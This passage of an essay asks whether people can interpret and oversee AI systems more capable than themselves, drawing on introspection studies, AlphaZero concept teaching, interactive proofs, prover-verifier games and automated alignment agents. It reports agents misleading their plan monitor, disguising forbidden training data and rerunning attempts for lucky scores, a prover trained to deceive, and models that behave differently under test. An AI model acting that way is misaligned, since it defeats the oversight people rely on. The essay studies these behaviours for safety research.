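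The model might have used very little self-knowledge, though. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could work out internally what it would say and then describe that answer. It would then have information that an outsider lacks, without having to observe how it reached the answer. Siyuan Song and other researchers found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, but that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explains.

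Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter test, in which a model must describe its own state better than another model that sees the same text. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the others. Any reader can use strange wording as a clue to high temperature.

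Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic avoid this problem by changing the model's activity directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he inserted the pattern for a concept while the model was processing an unrelated conversation, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. The conversation contained no clue to the concept, so an outsider could not have identified it by reading the text. This is better evidence of introspection than a correct guess about temperature, but it is far from a reliable explanation of the model's reasoning.

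Recent work hasn't settled whether models have privileged access to their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their own low-level internal signals, but says its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training.

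### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People can also try to learn from a subject that is better than they are. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju.

AlphaZero looks at many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the activity of its network along the continuation it chose, z⁺, with the activity along worse ones, z⁻. They looked for a list of numbers v such that

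v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If v meets this condition, it measures something that the chosen continuation has at least as much of as the others, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists can meet the condition, so they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to leave most of the numbers at zero.

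The researchers then checked whether a weaker network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the moves that illustrated the concept. This test ruled out 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Students learned the remaining concepts faster from positions that illustrated them than from random positions. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of these concepts because they didn't fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

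Each grandmaster received puzzles on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved them unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, gives these results without saying which player is which:

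| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains and two losses implies at least 0.3 across the concepts. Even with this correction, the average gain would be more than two standard errors above zero.

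No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from that set being easier. The players may also have learned to look for moves that seem odd to humans, rather than learning the particular concepts. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

The study is still evidence against the claim that people can't learn from a mind that outperforms them. However, the researchers chose concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The grandmasters learned to choose better moves, but not to explain how AlphaZero chooses them. Schut and colleagues also point out that teaching someone a concept doesn't give them AlphaZero's computing capacity.

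Such networks may also contain a lot that people don't yet have concepts for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which they call "alien". The AlphaZero study suggests that people may be able to learn some of the concepts they lack.

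### Checking an answer without being able to find it

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a well-known story, Cole did the multiplication on a blackboard without saying a word, and later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who knows long multiplication can check his answer in less than an hour. They don't need to trust him, know how he found the factors or be nearly as good at mathematics as he was.

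The gap between finding an answer and checking it can be much bigger for computers. In 2020 a team used many machines to factor a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the factors in a tiny fraction of a second. If an explanation of a mind were also much easier to check than to find, a more capable AI could find it and people could check it.

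Some claims are harder to check, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. Suppose Bob is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Ann says one is red and the other green. Bob hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

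Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described systems in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. Adi Shamir later showed that this works for any problem that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The prover can convince the checker of the right answer, even if finding it could take longer than the age of the universe, and the checker has only a tiny chance of accepting a false one.

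Bob gets very good evidence of a difference he can't see, but he still doesn't know what red looks like. Similarly, someone could verify a claim about a mind without understanding the mind. Such verification would help people decide whether to trust a system, but it wouldn't refute the self-understanding limit.

### Prover-verifier games

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a language model to give answers that a weaker model could verify. They used school mathematics problems, with a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and rewarded the prover for convincing it, in some rounds with correct solutions and in others with incorrect ones.

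As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, though they had taken no part in the training. But they became less accurate on the deceptive prover's work, so the training had also made its mistakes more convincing. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for being correct, its solutions became harder for people to check. A strong model's explanations therefore won't automatically become clearer as it improves.

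### When explanations of a mind can be checked

These methods work best when the claim is precise. Two numbers either multiply to give a third or they don't, and school mathematics problems have known answers. "This model is honest" has no comparably precise definition. Someone would first have to turn it into claims about what the model does in particular situations, and none of the later checks would catch a mistake made in that step.

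A claim that a model has a fault is also easier to check than a claim that it has none. If an AI interpreter identifies a circuit that supposedly makes a model insert bugs into code, people can switch the circuit off and see what happens. No single experiment can confirm that the model contains no such circuit. Interactive proofs can establish some claims of absence, such as that no input of a certain length makes a given network produce a given output. But the prover might need an impossible amount of computing, and the claim would have to be about exact outputs rather than intentions.

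People usually have to test a sample of cases instead. If an explanation correctly predicts the subject's behaviour in 3,000 random tests, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of that kind. This may be good enough for a translation program, but if a model answers a million questions a day, the explanation could still be wrong about almost 1,000 of them. The figure also doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests, or to a subject that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

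The checker also needs evidence that the interpreter can't fake. Bob can trust his test because Ann can't see the coin. People studying an AI need to know that the weights they examine are the ones in use, and they have to choose the test cases themselves. If they let the interpreter choose the cases, run the experiments and report the results, they are mostly taking its word.

### How weaker overseers perform

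In 2025 Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark measured how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones in four games. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

For an overseer with a general capability rating 400 points below that of the system it was overseeing, they estimated the following success rates:

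| Task | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates were lower still against stronger systems. They depend heavily on the task, so there is no single gap in capability at which oversight stops working. The results come from games between language models, so they don't directly show how a team of people with good tools would do.

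Even a capable overseer can fail if the subject keeps the evidence out of sight, as Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

### How people can trust a stronger interpreter

If people use a stronger AI to explain a system they don't understand, they need some reason to believe the AI. They could ask another AI to check the explanation, but then they would need a reason to believe that one. The same problem arises in logic when a stronger theory is used to prove a weaker one consistent, because the proof is only reassuring if there is reason to trust the stronger theory.

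*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose people use one generation of AI to work out how to make the next generation safe. Some of that research needs judgement and is hard to supervise, so it could contain a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Everyone would then be confident in a system that isn't safe.

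Adding reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If each of five reviewers misses 20 per cent of errors independently, about 1 in 3,000 errors (0.2⁵) will get past all of them. If the reviewers are five copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could all miss the same 20 per cent. People might do better with reviewers that work in different ways, including some that are less capable.

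People can stop this regress without an interpreter they trust completely, because they can test an explanation's predictions by experiment. For example, the experiment that replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant" would have been good evidence no matter who suggested it. The prediction has to be specific and made before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, a clever interpreter could find a plausible story for whatever happened.

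### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put some of these precautions into practice. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents research ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and share the score with the others.

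Before each trial, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it might work. The software then locked the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A separate program scored the trained model, and the researchers kept one test completely hidden from the agents. The best-scoring methods improved results on this hidden test for all ten problems, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on larger models.

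The researchers compared the agents with 28 people on seven of the problems. The people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. The comparison still shows that such agents can produce useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people.

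In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 against Sonnet 5's 156 on a general index of capability). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples and raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full safety training. A system can therefore improve a slightly more capable one, at least on behaviour that it can measure. But as with Thompson's circuits, improving a system doesn't require understanding it.

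The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had tested the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. One agent planned to disguise forbidden training material as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods the researchers reported came from an attempt they identified as cheating, but they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it may share some of the agents' blind spots.

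Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests can measure. They say their results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Explaining everything a model might do is much closer to that kind of research than reducing its score on a test for flattery is.

### A team as the interpreter

The interpreter of an advanced AI system is likely to be a team of people with computers and AI assistants. If the team has a copy of the system, it can use the copy to solve any problem the system can, so the team as a whole is at least as capable as the system. If the team can also solve one problem that the system can't, it is more capable. A rule that the interpreter must be more capable than the subject therefore wouldn't rule out much.

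The rule would be an obstacle only if the people in the team had to be more capable than the subject without help. The evidence so far doesn't support that requirement. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, which plays better than they do, and a smaller Llama was a better interpreter than a larger one because it could read the subject's activity more easily. An interpreter needs particular skills, such as reading the subject's activity and designing good experiments, and general capability doesn't guarantee them. But AlphaZero is better than people at only a few games, and nobody has yet tested whether people can interpret a system that is better than they are at nearly everything, including interpretability.

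A team could also succeed without any of its human members understanding the result. Its AI assistants might find an explanation too long for anyone to read, while the people checked the explanation's predictions. The people would then be in Bob's position, with good evidence for something they couldn't see themselves. If the tests covered the right dangers, this could be enough for a regulator deciding whether to let an AI system run a power station, though it wouldn't satisfy a scientist who wanted to know how the system thinks.
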